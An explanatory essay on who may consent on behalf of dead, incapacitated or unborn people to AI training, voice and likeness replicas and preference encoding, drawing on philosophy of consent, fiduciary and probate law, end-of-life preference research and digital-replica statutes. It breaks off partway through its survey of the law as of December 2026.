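# Consent on behalf of people who cannot be asked, in AI training and emulation

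## Who cannot be asked, and who may answer for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can learn from a particular person's records, imitate that person's voice and manner, or act on that person's values. Ordinarily, a developer can ask the person for consent first. An absent person is someone who cannot be asked because they are dead, lack the capacity to decide, or do not exist yet. A proxy is anyone who decides for an absent person. Law and medical ethics have long used proxies. For example, executors pay a dead person's debts, and relatives choose treatments for unconscious patients. Nobody designed these arrangements with AI in mind, and it is unsettled how far they apply to it.

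A daughter might pay a company to build a chatbot that answers the way her dead father did, using the messages he sent her. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces such projects back to the mid-2010s. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in an accident. In 2021 Joshua Barbeau made headlines for talking to a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death, on a website called Project December. OpenAI, which supplied the site's language model, temporarily cut off the site's access, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent.

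"Who may say yes?" involves three questions. The first is who has standing. The daughter may be entitled to decide, or her brother, her mother or the executor of the will may have a better claim. The second is what standard binds whoever decides. The daughter might have to choose what her father would have chosen, or what is good for him, or she might be free to choose what she prefers. The third is what evidence she must show before the company can rely on her answer.

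Knowledge of a person's wishes, legal authority and standing to speak for them may belong to different people. A daughter may know her father's mind better than anyone, yet the legal authority may rest with an executor who barely knew him. When fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him, his parents objected that it "exposed scars" and that nobody had obtained their consent. Their complaint was about standing. If the fans had produced a letter from Qiao welcoming such avatars, they would have had good evidence of his wishes but still no standing, and it is not obvious who should have prevailed.

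### What consent does

In *Consent*, Dougherty defines permissive consent as consent that releases people from duties. The philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* puts the same idea in terms of rights, saying that consent is valid when it successfully waives a right. A patient who agrees to an operation waives her right not to be cut by the surgeon, so the surgeon does not wrong her by cutting her.

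Proxies are problematic because each claim belongs to a particular person. The daughter can waive her own claims, such as any over her half of the conversation. Her consent does not waive the claim her brother has through his messages in the same family thread, and by itself it does not waive any claim her father may have (philosophers dispute whether the dead have interests at all). To release the company from a duty it owes to her father, she needs authority from his appointment of her, a will, a statute or a court order. Her affection for him does not give her that authority, though being his daughter may help her get it.

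Consent is also narrower than people tend to assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them under a certain description, and the consent may no longer apply if that description changes. In Spitale and Germani's example, someone might be happy for their family to read their diary after the funeral but object to an AI system using it to generate new statements in their name.

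### Four things that go by the name of consent

Actual consent is consent that the person really gave. It can be express, like a signature, or tacit, like a patient's silence when a nurse approaches with a syringe, which counts as consent by convention. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, adds that a person can actually consent to something in a situation that is so far only imagined, as when someone promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the mechanic's. A prior directive, in which a person still able to decide says what others may do once that person can no longer be asked, is consent of this kind. If the father wrote "you may make a chatbot of me when I'm gone", he consented, and the daughter doesn't need to guess whether he would have.

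Presumed consent is more ambiguous. Governments invoke it for policies that let hospitals take organs from the dead unless the person objected in life. It can mean that the person presumably did consent, silently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with the critics of this reading, because failing to carry a card that forbids organ removal is not agreeing to it. It can also mean that the person presumably would have consented, since most people would and nothing suggests that this one differed. The silent version is especially weak for the father's chatbot, because there is no convention that not objecting to a replica counts as accepting one, and many of the dead never heard of the idea. The best argument for organ policies does not depend on consent, but on the recipient gaining enormously while the dead donor loses little. The company cannot use that argument, because a chatbot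 may comfort a daughter but helps her far less than a kidney helps its recipient.

Hypothetical consent is what the person would have said if someone had asked. Stark quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," rather than a weaker form of an actual one. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out why many philosophers agree. Consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until its holder uses it, just as water that would have been available in other circumstances does not help a thirsty person. A further objection is that the hypothetical agreement seems redundant. If the father would have agreed because he wanted his daughter to have some comfort, then her comfort is the reason for building the chatbot, and his hypothetical agreement adds nothing to it.

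Enoch thinks these objections prove less than they seem to. He imagines two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions and would benefit equally. One is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments would lead her to refuse. Neither has said anything to the doctor, yet the two cases differ morally, and the natural way to describe the difference is by what each would have said. Enoch explains this by dividing autonomy into two concerns. Nonalienation is being treated by others in keeping with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say on what is one's own to decide. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. If Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she cannot defend herself by pointing to what he would have decided under other conditions. An unconscious patient cannot have the final say, so in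 that case hypothetical consent may be enough to make the transfusion permissible.

The emergency room example should not be stretched very far, because the patient will die without a transfusion, while the chatbot is not urgent and somebody had years in which to ask the father. Enoch also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Plenty of people probably feel that way about their private messages. It is safer for a proxy to treat "he would have wanted it" as a reason to act, sometimes a strong one, and to get permission from another source. As with the Christian Scientist, good evidence that the father would have refused counts against the chatbot even when someone with full legal standing says yes.

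The remaining option is proxy consent, in which one person makes an actual decision about another. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, doubts that decisions by relatives, doctors or courts are consent; they may just be practical ways of settling what happens to someone. Even if the person chose the proxy, the proxy's authority is a problem. If it equals the person's own, the proxy could appoint another proxy, and control would pass to people the person never picked. If it is weaker, nobody has to respect the proxy's decision as they would the person's own. Wrigley concludes that appointing a proxy gives people less control over their future treatment than they may expect. A company should therefore give a proxy's signature less weight than it would have given the father's.

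### Estates, surrogates and trustees

The estate is the executor, heirs or rights holders who control what a dead person left. An executor's authority comes from the will, statute and court orders. Under Maine's probate code, in the Maine Legislature's *General duties; relation and liability to persons interested in estate*, the executor must follow the will, but must use the office "for the best interests of successors to the estate" and respect the rights of creditors with allowed claims, the surviving spouse and dependent children. All of these people are living. In Arizona, heirs and beneficiaries can sue an executor personally for losses caused by improper use of power, according to KEYTLaw's *Statutory Duties of Personal Representatives of an Arizona Probate*. If the daughter is both executor and sole heir, hardly anyone apart from creditors, who care about money, could hold her to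 account for how she uses her father's voice.

A surrogate decides for a living person who lacks capacity. The best source of authority is that person's own appointment, made while they could still decide. Wrigley explains this through precedent autonomy, the idea that the right to run one's own life includes deciding now for a later self. If the person appointed no one, the law may authorise relatives or a court may choose someone. A relative without legal authority can only advise. The surrogate owes the duty to the patient, who is alive to benefit or suffer from the decision. Courts have the final say on who may decide, and they are cautious. Wrigley notes that a court would be unlikely to allow the forced sterilisation of a person without capacity merely because someone judged it to be in that person's best interests; there would have to be a pressing health need. Wrigley is writing about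 medical treatment, though, and a surrogate who may consent to dialysis does not obviously have the power to license recordings of the patient's voice.

A trustee holds assets or power for the benefit of others, who may include people not yet born. The document that creates the trust gives the trustee authority, and trust law imposes duties on how it is used. If a trustee breaches those duties, Maine Legislature's *LD 921*, the bill behind the state's trust code, lets a court order an account of what the trustee did, undo the act, cut the trustee's pay or remove the trustee. But someone has to bring the matter to court, and beneficiaries who do not exist yet cannot do that themselves.

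Trustees and executors are both fiduciaries, which means they must use their power over another's affairs for that other's benefit. They must serve only the beneficiaries (the duty of loyalty), manage their affairs as diligently as a prudent person would (the duty of care), and not make deals in which they are also the other party (the ban on self-dealing). Under the Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, a beneficiary can have a conflicted transaction set aside unless, for example, the terms of the trust authorised it, a court approved it or the beneficiary agreed to it. The statute presumes a conflict when a trustee deals with a spouse, a sibling, a child or a company in which the trustee has a stake that might affect the trustee's judgment. Maine applies the same loyalty rules to executors. An executor who owns shares in a chatbot company and sells it the father's messages has a conflict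 of interest, even if the price is fair.

### How a proxy should choose

Fiduciary duty determines whom the proxy must serve but gives little guidance on how to choose for a person whose wishes are in doubt. The main standards for that come from medicine. Under substituted judgment, the proxy decides as the person would have decided, while under best interests, the proxy chooses what is best for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* links substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and best interests to beneficence. In the orthodox order it describes, the proxy follows a directive if there is one, otherwise reconstructs the person's decision from past choices and values, and falls back on best interests only when that is impossible. Not everyone accepts this order; Wrigley cites the philosopher John Harris as an advocate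 of best interests.

Substituted judgment requires knowledge that proxies often lack. The few studies that Wrigley cites suggest that even close relatives are not very good at predicting a patient's decisions. Some researchers therefore propose a preference predictor, a model that estimates what a particular person would choose. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications on the idea and knew of no working prototype for clinical use. One proposed version would adapt a language model to the patient's own data. The daughter's company might try something similar, but it would have to let a model learn from the father's messages before it could estimate whether he would have allowed that.

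### What an absent person still has

The dead had wishes but no longer experience anything. The father cannot enjoy the chatbot or be embarrassed by it, so it makes sense to ask what he wanted, but little sense to ask what would be good for him now.

A living person without capacity has present experiences and may also have past wishes. Someone with advanced dementia may once have held firm views about privacy and may now simply like hearing a familiar voice, and the proxy has to consider both. If a person has never been able to make such decisions, then on the orthodox view the proxy cannot reconstruct what they would have chosen and must work from their best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against applying that standard too crudely. A person who cannot weigh up a complicated treatment may still care deeply about painting or a particular friend, and what is best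 for them depends on what they care about.

People not yet born have no past wishes or present experience to guide a trustee. The trustee can reason about what nearly anyone would need, such as health or the freedom to make their own choices, but cannot know what the unborn would say if asked.

### Three things a proxy might permit

Training on records means letting a model learn from what a person wrote, said or did. An archive might give a developer ten thousand letters by people long dead, which would make up a tiny part of the training text for a general language model. The model's users might never encounter anything recognisable as one of the letter writers.

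Emulation means making a system that stands in for a particular person. A replica imitates someone's voice, appearance or way of answering. Spitale and Germani report that the Chinese company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech months after his death. Whole-mind emulation, which is hypothetical and far more ambitious, would reconstruct a person's mind on a computer from a detailed scan of the brain. For example, the keeper of a preserved brain could have it scanned and run the result.

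Preference encoding means building a person's or group's values into how an AI system behaves, whether or not the system sounds like them. For example, a water authority might instruct an AI system that manages its reservoirs to give weight to what people living a century from now would want.

A single request can involve more than one of these acts. The daughter's chatbot is a replica, and making it may also involve training a model on her father's messages. Because a person consents to an act as it is described, consent to one of these acts does not by itself cover the other.

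### The order of the work

Anyone who has to answer the daughter should first look for instructions her father left, since those may settle the matter. If they don't, the next step is to establish what kind of proxy is answering and how far that proxy's powers go. An estate or a surrogate must then test any claim about what the person would have wanted, while a trustee for the unborn has no such claim to test and needs a different basis. It makes sense to consider the act itself only after these steps, because authority that is enough for training on old letters may be far from enough for emulating a mind or fixing a group's values in a machine. If the proxy says yes, somebody must still be able to challenge the permission later and to withdraw it. One can then say which proxies may legitimately permit which uses.

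## Finding and reading the instructions a person left

Instructions the father left can spare his daughter and the company much guesswork, but only if they are genuine, he was capable of making such decisions when he gave them, and they cover what she now proposes. Most problems arise with the last condition, because many people wrote their instructions before they had heard of replicas.

### Where to look

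The will is the obvious place to start, but it may not help much, because lawyers write wills mainly to dispose of property. If a will leaves "my papers and recordings" to the daughter, the company can learn who owns them, but not whether she may have his voice cloned.

Doctors consult an advance directive about medical treatment when a patient is alive but unable to decide. It will rarely mention data or likeness, but a general statement about privacy may help someone interpret a vaguer instruction elsewhere. Many online platforms also have a legacy setting, where users choose who gets their account data after they die.

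Some people will have signed a contract with a replica company. Creatives Unite's *An 'AI afterlife' is now a real option* describes these customers as licensing data about themselves while they are alive, and asks what happens if the technology becomes outdated, the business closes or someone sells the data on. People may also have left a statement in a video, an email or a family thread. These statements can be the clearest evidence of what a person wanted, but they usually lack the formalities the law requires of a will.

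It is worth searching all five places, even after finding an instruction in one, and noting the date and exact words of each instruction.

### When instructions conflict

In the United States, the most detailed ranking comes from the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model statute that most states have adopted in some form. It governs when a company that holds a person's accounts must disclose their contents to an executor or another fiduciary. It applies this order of priority:

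1. A direction the person gave through the company's own online tool, provided the tool let them change or delete it at any time.
2. A direction in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record.
3. The company's terms of service.
4. The act's default rules, if the terms do not deal with the matter.

*Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, a guide to the statute from the estate-planning company Trust & Will, gives Google's Inactive Account Manager and Facebook's Legacy Contact as examples of online tools. If the father named his sister in Google's tool in 2019, then made a will in 2022 that gave his daughter access to all his accounts, the sister gets the Google data under the act, even though the will is more recent. The commissioners reasoned that a setting for one particular account is the clearest possible sign of what the person wanted done with it. That seems right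 if the person thought about the setting, but less so if they clicked through it in a minute and forgot it. A bill in the Wisconsin Legislature instead put the will ahead of the tool.

An email or a video might count as an "other record", because the act defines a record as information on a tangible medium, or in electronic storage, that someone can retrieve in perceivable form. General terms of service cannot override a direction of either kind if the user accepted them without any separate, deliberate act. If the father left no direction and the terms do not cover the matter, his executor can get a catalogue of whom he wrote to and when. To get the messages, the executor needs a court order or evidence that the father consented to disclosure. The company does not have to hand over anything he deleted, because the commissioners take deletion as a good indication that he did not want a fiduciary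 to see it.

All of this concerns disclosure, and there is no comparable ranking for instructions about replicas. A sensible approach is to prefer an instruction about replicas to one about recordings in general, and a later instruction to an earlier one that is equally specific. A late text message may not change who inherits the recordings, since revoking a will takes more than that, but it is good evidence that the father changed his mind about the chatbot. If a permission and a refusal still conflict, I would expect a careful company to follow the refusal for the time being, because the daughter can build the chatbot later but can't take back what it has already told people.

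### Access is not permission to imitate

An executor who obtains the father's emails under the act may use them to find his unpaid bills. The executor gains no rights that the father did not have, and owes duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. A fiduciary's authority over a digital asset also "may not be used to impersonate the user". The same ban covers a person the user named in an online tool.

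The commissioners were writing in 2015 and were probably thinking of people who post from a dead relative's account. The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that answers friends from the father's own Messenger account. It is less clear whether it would cover a chatbot that runs on the company's website and learned from a downloaded copy of his emails. This ambiguity doesn't help the daughter much, because the act is about access to records. The Uniform Law Commission's comments explain that access does not make a fiduciary the owner of an asset or entitle them to engage in transactions with it, so she would have to find the power to build a replica somewhere else.

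She may not need the act, because the messages her father sent her are already on her phone. But having them doesn't show that he consented to any other use, since he sent them for her to read.

### Reading the scope

Suppose the daughter finds a clause from 2015: "Use my recordings to remember me." She wants a clone of her father's voice that answers new questions. The table lists the questions to ask about any instruction and the answers for this clause.

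| Point | Question | The 2015 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What did the person want the material used for? | Remembrance |
| Audience | Who may see or hear the result? | Unstated, though "remember" suggests people who knew him |
| New speech | May a system produce words the person never said? | Unstated, though "my recordings" suggests existing ones |
| Duration | When does the permission end? | Unstated |
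| Commercial use | May anyone sell the result or advertise with it? | Unstated, and hard to fit under remembrance |
| Successor technology | Does the permission extend to later inventions? | "Use" is broad, but nothing shows that he had cloning in mind |

The daughter has a reasonable argument. Her father named a goal and left the means open, as people often do when they cannot foresee what will be available. If someone had invented a better loudspeaker in 2016, nobody would think she needed new permission to play his recordings through it. She might add that hearing him answer would help her remember him better than a folder of audio files would.

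But a loudspeaker plays what he said, while a voice clone that tells her whether to sell the house produces an opinion he never gave, in a voice she has trusted all her life. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note that pre-recorded answers, retrieved excerpts, scripted branches and open-ended generation relate to their sources in different ways. They add that if a system generates fluent speech with no visible source record, listeners have no obvious way to trace it back to anything the person supplied. The clause clearly covers playing the recordings, and it probably covers a system that searches them and plays the most relevant clip. The company StoryFile does something similar with pre-recorded video, according to Grieshaber and Hadero (2024) in *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives*. A clone that reads the father's own letters aloud is a borderline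 case, because he wrote the words but the clone performs them.

The clause does not give the daughter permission for a clone that answers new questions. She can still use the clause as evidence that her father liked the idea of his family listening to him after his death, which may matter if someone later has to judge what he would have wanted.

### Refusing, and writing it down

The actor Robin Williams left a much more precise instruction. CBS News' *Robin Williams restricted use of his image for 25 years* reports that his trust passed the rights to his name, signature, image and likeness to a charity, the Windfall Foundation, and restricted the use of his likeness until 11 August 2039, 25 years after his death. The restriction blocks advertisements featuring him, holograms of him and digitally inserting him into a film, so it deals with successor technology and new performances in a way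 that the father's clause does not.

California's right over a dead celebrity's likeness lasts 70 years. According to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams' kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court*, the foundation will therefore have the right to exploit Williams's likeness for the remaining 45. Williams's own refusal ends in 2039, and he chose the foundation to decide after that. It will still have to decide whether he would have minded a particular use, because the end of his refusal is not consent to every use.

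His refusal has legal force because California gave him a property right that he could put in trust. The Bar Association notes that this right might have ended when he died if the state had not extended it beyond death. Adam Yauch of the Beastie Boys, who died in 2012, restricted the use of both his likeness and his music. Keystone Law points out that the musician Prince, by contrast, made no provision for his publicity rights.

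An ordinary person who writes "no replicas" in a will cannot count on the same result. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki, who thinks that people with strong preferences should record them anyway. The legal effect is uncertain and varies by place, but the family will at least know what the person wanted, and the law may later recognize such instructions. *Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026) proposes a move in that direction, putting "ante-mortem autonomy" first among four principles for regulating digital replicas, with Brazil's reform of its civil code in mind.

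A useful clause answers the questions in the table. A refusal might read: "Nobody may make or use a system that speaks, writes or appears as me, by any present or future method. My family may keep and play my recordings." A permission needs more detail. It might read: "My children may have a private system that answers in my voice, including with words I never said, for ten years after my death. Nobody may sell it, advertise with it or show it to the public." It is also sensible to name someone to decide anything the clause does not cover, and to make the platform settings match, because under the uniform act a forgotten setting can override the will on access to an account. A lawyer should check the wording against local law.

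### Taking part before death

Some people go beyond leaving a clause and help make the replica themselves. John Vlahos had stage 4 lung cancer when his son James, a journalist, began recording his life story. IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot* reports that the transcripts ran to 91,000 words over 203 pages. James used them to make Dadbot, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. In Texas Public Radio's *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father* (2017), he explains that he typed in the bot's lines and the replies he thought a user might give, each of which led to another line. When he asked Dadbot for a song, it played a recording of his father singing.

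James had begun what he called a conventional oral history project when he realized he could also make a bot. Because the purpose changed partway through, John's agreement to record his life story with his son did not cover becoming a chatbot. Permission for Dadbot therefore has to rest on something other than the recordings. However, James chose every line, and anyone with the transcript could check the bot's lines against what John had said.

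Michael Bommer was terminally ill with colon cancer when he became the first client of Eternos, a company whose service costs $15,000 to set up. Eternos asks clients to record 300 phrases, then builds a model of their voice, which they can train further by answering questions about their lives and opinions. The system generates new answers instead of repeating stored ones. When Bommer tried it in front of reporters and asked about his first date with his wife, Anett, it replied that it remembered the date "very, very well" and described how they had met. He and Anett had previewed the model, and in Eternos' press release *Terminally Ill Man Will Leave Behind an AI Powered Talisman*, he called the result "simply astounding".

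Bommer's consent is about as good as prior consent to a replica gets, because he knew that the system would produce new speech, heard it do so, and intended it for his family. But he could approve only the version he tried. Grieshaber and Hadero report that Eternos combined its own model with language models from other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI. If one of those companies replaces its model, the replica's answers may change while its voice stays the same. Eternos's chief executive, Robert LoCascio, said that the rights belong to the client and can pass to relatives, but that does not settle what an heir may do with them.

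Shi and DiFranzo treat both cases as participation before death. They note that such participation may leave open who inherits control, whether the provider may change the system, whether it may be used in new domains, and whether relatives can remove material they shared. The story of a first date, for example, belongs to two people. Anett was unsure whether she would use the system at all. Clients often cannot learn about these matters before they sign up. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public documents of 93 memorial, companion and voice-cloning systems and found little information about consent or authority in 82 of them.

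### Whether people still want what they wrote

An instruction records what someone wanted on the day they gave it. Little research has examined whether people change their minds about replicas, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people more than once about the care they would want near death. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among people who had done some advance planning, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

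*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a newer review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, is less reassuring. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues suspect that earlier reviews found stability because researchers in the underlying studies asked patients only twice, a short time apart. However, the two reviews measure slightly different things. The newer review counts someone who wavers once and then returns to the original view as unstable, though the original document would still have served that person well.

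People can also change their minds within a single session. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to make decisions about resuscitation for them. Each person set out their values, then worked through five scenarios, deciding each time before seeing the agent's recommendation. Nine of the 15 revised at least one preference. Their views on which daily activities mattered stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and the pain or cost they would accept changed more. Some of these revisions were attempts to steer the agent, so not all of them show a change of mind.

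The agent's recommendation matched the participant's own prior choice in only 56 of 75 decisions, but participants endorsed it in 65. In the other nine, they had just chosen the opposite and changed their minds after the agent's recommendation. The study is small, but it gives a reason to be wary if a replica company helps its clients write their instructions. A client who has just heard an impressive demonstration may agree to more than they would have at home.

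This evidence doesn't justify ignoring an instruction because the person might have changed their mind. The father can no longer change his, and a relative who could set aside his words on that ground could set aside any instruction. A living person with dementia is a harder case, because their present wishes may conflict with their old ones. The evidence does support giving more weight to an instruction that someone repeated over the years or gave after trying the technology. It also gives some support to treating an old refusal as more durable than an old permission, but only if people feel about replicas as they do about ventilators, which nobody has shown.

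### When the person left nothing

Many people will die without leaving any instruction about replicas, so the default matters a great deal. An opt-in rule forbids making a replica unless the person agreed to it, while an opt-out rule allows it unless the person objected.

Organ donation is the usual model for choosing between opt-in and opt-out. England has had an opt-out system since 2020, but nurses still talk to the family, and in practice doctors do not take organs if the family firmly refuses. American states use opt-in, and relatives generally have no legal power to cancel a donor's registration, but they can usually agree to donation themselves if the person never registered or refused. In both places, when the person left no decision, who gets to decide for them matters at least as much as which default applies.

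Relatives are often the people who want a replica made. A family that stops surgeons from taking organs acts as a check on outsiders. But if a daughter wants a replica of her father, and she may consent for him because he left no instructions, she is approving her own request.

Iwasaki tested how much a dead person's wishes matter to the public. In August 2023, he asked 222 adults in the United States to imagine Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are considering a service that would use her texts, audio and images to recreate her as a "virtual android". Participants first rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, without knowing what Catherine wanted. Iwasaki then told a randomly chosen group that she had agreed and the rest that she had objected, and both groups rated the plan again. The second ratings were about two points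 higher when she had agreed than when she had objected. De Gruyter reports that 58% found the plan acceptable if she had agreed and 3% if she had objected.

Every group learned something new, so the two points show the difference between a yes and a no, but not how much a yes adds when the person's wishes are unknown. The earlier answers give some idea of this, with 11% finding the plan acceptable when nobody knew Catherine's wishes and 27% when her parents had agreed. When asked about themselves, 59% said they would not want friends to recreate them in this way, and 28% said they would. These are reactions to one short story about an android, and people might be more relaxed about a private text chatbot.

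Iwasaki uses a simple model to argue for opt-in. Let b be the net benefit a person expects from having a replica made of them, which is negative for people who dislike the idea, and let e be the cost of recording a wish. Under opt-in, people say yes only if b is greater than e. Under opt-out, they say no only if b is less than −e. People whose b is between −e and e stay silent under either rule, so the default applies to them. Suppose someone would pay $60 to avoid a replica but $100 to avoid the trouble of recording a wish. They will not object, so opt-out exposes them to a replica they did not want. If most people dislike the idea, opt-in avoids many of these mistakes and requires fewer people to record a wish.

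The model is weakest in how it handles relatives. It includes the benefit to them, and if that is large enough, opt-out can score better than opt-in even though most people mildly dislike replicas. Iwasaki considers this unrealistic, because relatives who respect a person's wishes will not enjoy a replica that the person did not want. I am less sure, since a grieving daughter may very much want a chatbot of her father that he would have found only slightly distasteful. Supporters of opt-out can also argue that people with strong objections are the most likely to record them, and that opt-in denies comfort to families whose dead would have been delighted to help but never thought to write that down.

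Even so, opt-in seems the better default for replicas that produce new speech. Silence is weak evidence that someone accepted the idea, and a person who would have hated the result is no longer there to object. The case for opt-in is much weaker for playing old recordings at home, which families have long done without written permission. If the father left no instruction, his daughter can listen to his voicemails, but the company should not treat his silence as permission to build a replica that talks to her.

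## What an estate can permit for the dead

The father said nothing about replicas, so his daughter may hope that his estate can give the company permission on his behalf. The estate can waive his claims only if he still has them, and philosophers disagree about whether the dead have any.

### Whether there is anyone to wrong

Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once it is present we no longer exist. Ernest Partridge built on this view in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), arguing that the dead have no interests because an interest needs someone to whom things can matter. He still defended respecting the dead, because living people make plans that reach past their deaths, and a general practice of respect lets them expect the same treatment later.

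In *On Harming the Dead* (1987), Joan Callahan argues that the dead cannot be wronged and tries to explain why so many people feel that they can. In her view, we carry out a will because the heirs have a claim to the property, or because what the dead person wanted was worth doing anyway. If neither reason applies, she thought, we may still feel that we owe it to the dead person, but that feeling does not give us a duty.

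George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), and Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), reply that the victim is the person who once lived. The father, while alive, wanted his letters to stay private. Publishing them after the funeral defeats the living man's wish, even though he never finds out. One objection is that an event cannot harm someone at an earlier time. Pitcher answers that later events often make things true of earlier people without changing them. If the world were destroyed during the next president's term, the current president would already be the second to last, though nobody could know it yet. Feinberg accepts the result that a person is in a harmed condition from the moment he acquires an interest that others will later defeat. Critics find that hard to believe of a man whose life was going well by every ordinary measure.

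Suppose the company builds a replica of the father that is kinder than he was. It tells callers that he forgave his brother, though he refused to do so for as long as he lived, for reasons he considered serious. The daughter and the brother are both happy with this, and no living person minds.

In Partridge's view, the replica does not harm the father. Partridge could still object that living people would worry about their own reputations if families routinely rewrote the dead, but one private replica that everyone likes would hardly cause that worry. Callahan could say that the falsehood deprives the living of a true picture of the man, but the people deprived are the ones who enjoy the replica. For Pitcher and Feinberg, the answer would depend on what the father cared about. If his refusal mattered to him, a system that reverses it in his own voice sets back his interest, even if the result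 flatters him. It may not do so if he cared more about peace in the family than about being right.

The last answer fits the case best, because it explains why the father's reasons for refusing seem relevant even when everyone alive would rather forget them. A sceptic can reply that they seem relevant only because we imagine him listening. The dispute affects what an heir can authorise. If Partridge and Callahan are right, only the living have claims, and heirs who speak for them can settle the matter. On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, the father still has a claim after his daughter signs, unless he gave her the power to waive it. A cautious company would get the estate's permission wherever the law requires it, and look separately into what the father wanted.

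### What estates were built for

An executor collects what the dead person owned, pays the debts and taxes, and distributes the rest. The property may include rights against other people, such as an unpaid loan or a royalty contract, which the executor can enforce in court. The executor can do all this without knowing what the dead person wanted, beyond what the will says about who gets what.

Some places have added a right over a person's likeness to the things an heir can own. It is tempting to conclude that whoever owns the likeness may speak as the person, but the steps in between do not hold up:

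1. The heir owns a right to exclude, which means that she can stop strangers from using her father's voice.
2. When she licenses the voice to a company, she gives up that objection. The company is now safe from a lawsuit by her.
3. The company's replica then says "I forgive you" or "sell the house". To count as the father's statements, these would need his authority.
4. In ordinary life people can lend that authority to an agent, whom they can instruct, correct and dismiss. An agent's authority normally ends when the person who gave it dies, and so does a power of attorney.
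5. The executor who takes over signs as executor. She can settle her father's debts, but she cannot make a new will for him, vote for him or apologise for him.

The estate's licence therefore makes the replica lawful, but it does not make the replica's opinions those of the dead person. Similarly, an heir who inherits her father's house can keep trespassers out, but she does not learn from owning it what he would have thought of her changes to it. This distinction matters most when listeners may act on what a replica says, as when a family in Arizona had an AI version of a dead man address the court that was sentencing his killer.

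### The case for letting heirs decide

The best argument for letting heirs decide is that somebody has to, and they are better placed than anyone else. A daughter who knew her father for forty years can tell at once that he would never have called anyone "buddy", or that he told the story about the boat differently from his emulation. A judge would need weeks of testimony to learn a fraction of this, and the company has a financial interest in the decision because it wants to sell the emulation.

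Relatives also have a stake of their own. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, in The Hastings Center's *Griefbots Are Here, Raising Questions of Privacy and Well-being*, reports that nearly 96% of people in his study of grieving kept up some engagement with the dead, through dreams, conversations or letters. A replica intrudes on that relationship or becomes part of it, so it would be strange to give relatives no say. Klugman also mentions a proposal for consent from the people whose data go into the system, their heirs, and the mourners who will use it.

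Taking the decision away from heirs does not return it to the person who died. If nobody can give permission, families lose replicas that the dead would have welcomed, but any stranger with a few recordings can make one unless somebody has the power to refuse.

These are good reasons, but they support a power to refuse better than a power to permit. The daughter's knowledge of her father makes her good at spotting a false replica, and her grief gives her a reason to stop strangers from making one. If she wants the replica herself, the same grief may lead her to overlook its faults. A mistaken permission is also harder to undo than a mistaken refusal.

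### The law in December 2026

Legislatures have mostly treated the problem as one of property. The table compares the main statutes and proposals.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who decides after death | Duration after death | Do the dead person's wishes bind the heir? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1836 | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | Whoever received the right by contract, trust or will; otherwise close relatives with more than half of it | 70 years | Only through a contract or trust that limits the heir |
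| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Executor or administrator, heirs, or people named in the will | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | No general duty to follow them |
| New York, section 50-f | Performers and other people with a commercially valuable identity who lived in the state | Whoever received the right; otherwise close relatives | 40 years | Only through a contract or trust that limits the heir |
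| Federal NO FAKES bill, as introduced | Everyone | Whoever inherits or acquires the right | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | No general duty to follow them |
| Denmark, draft law | Performers, and everyone's personal characteristics | Not named in the draft's consent rule for performers | 50 years | Not settled by that rule |
| China, draft rules and Civil Code | Everyone | Spouse, children and parents can sue | No fixed term | No general duty to follow them |

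California had long required consent to sell products with a dead celebrity's face, but it exempted most films, songs and other entertainment. California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) narrowed that exemption. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording without consent now owes at least $10,000. News, satire, scholarship and fleeting uses are exempt. Documentaries and biographies are too, unless their makers intend to mislead people into thinking the replica is an authentic recording and succeed.

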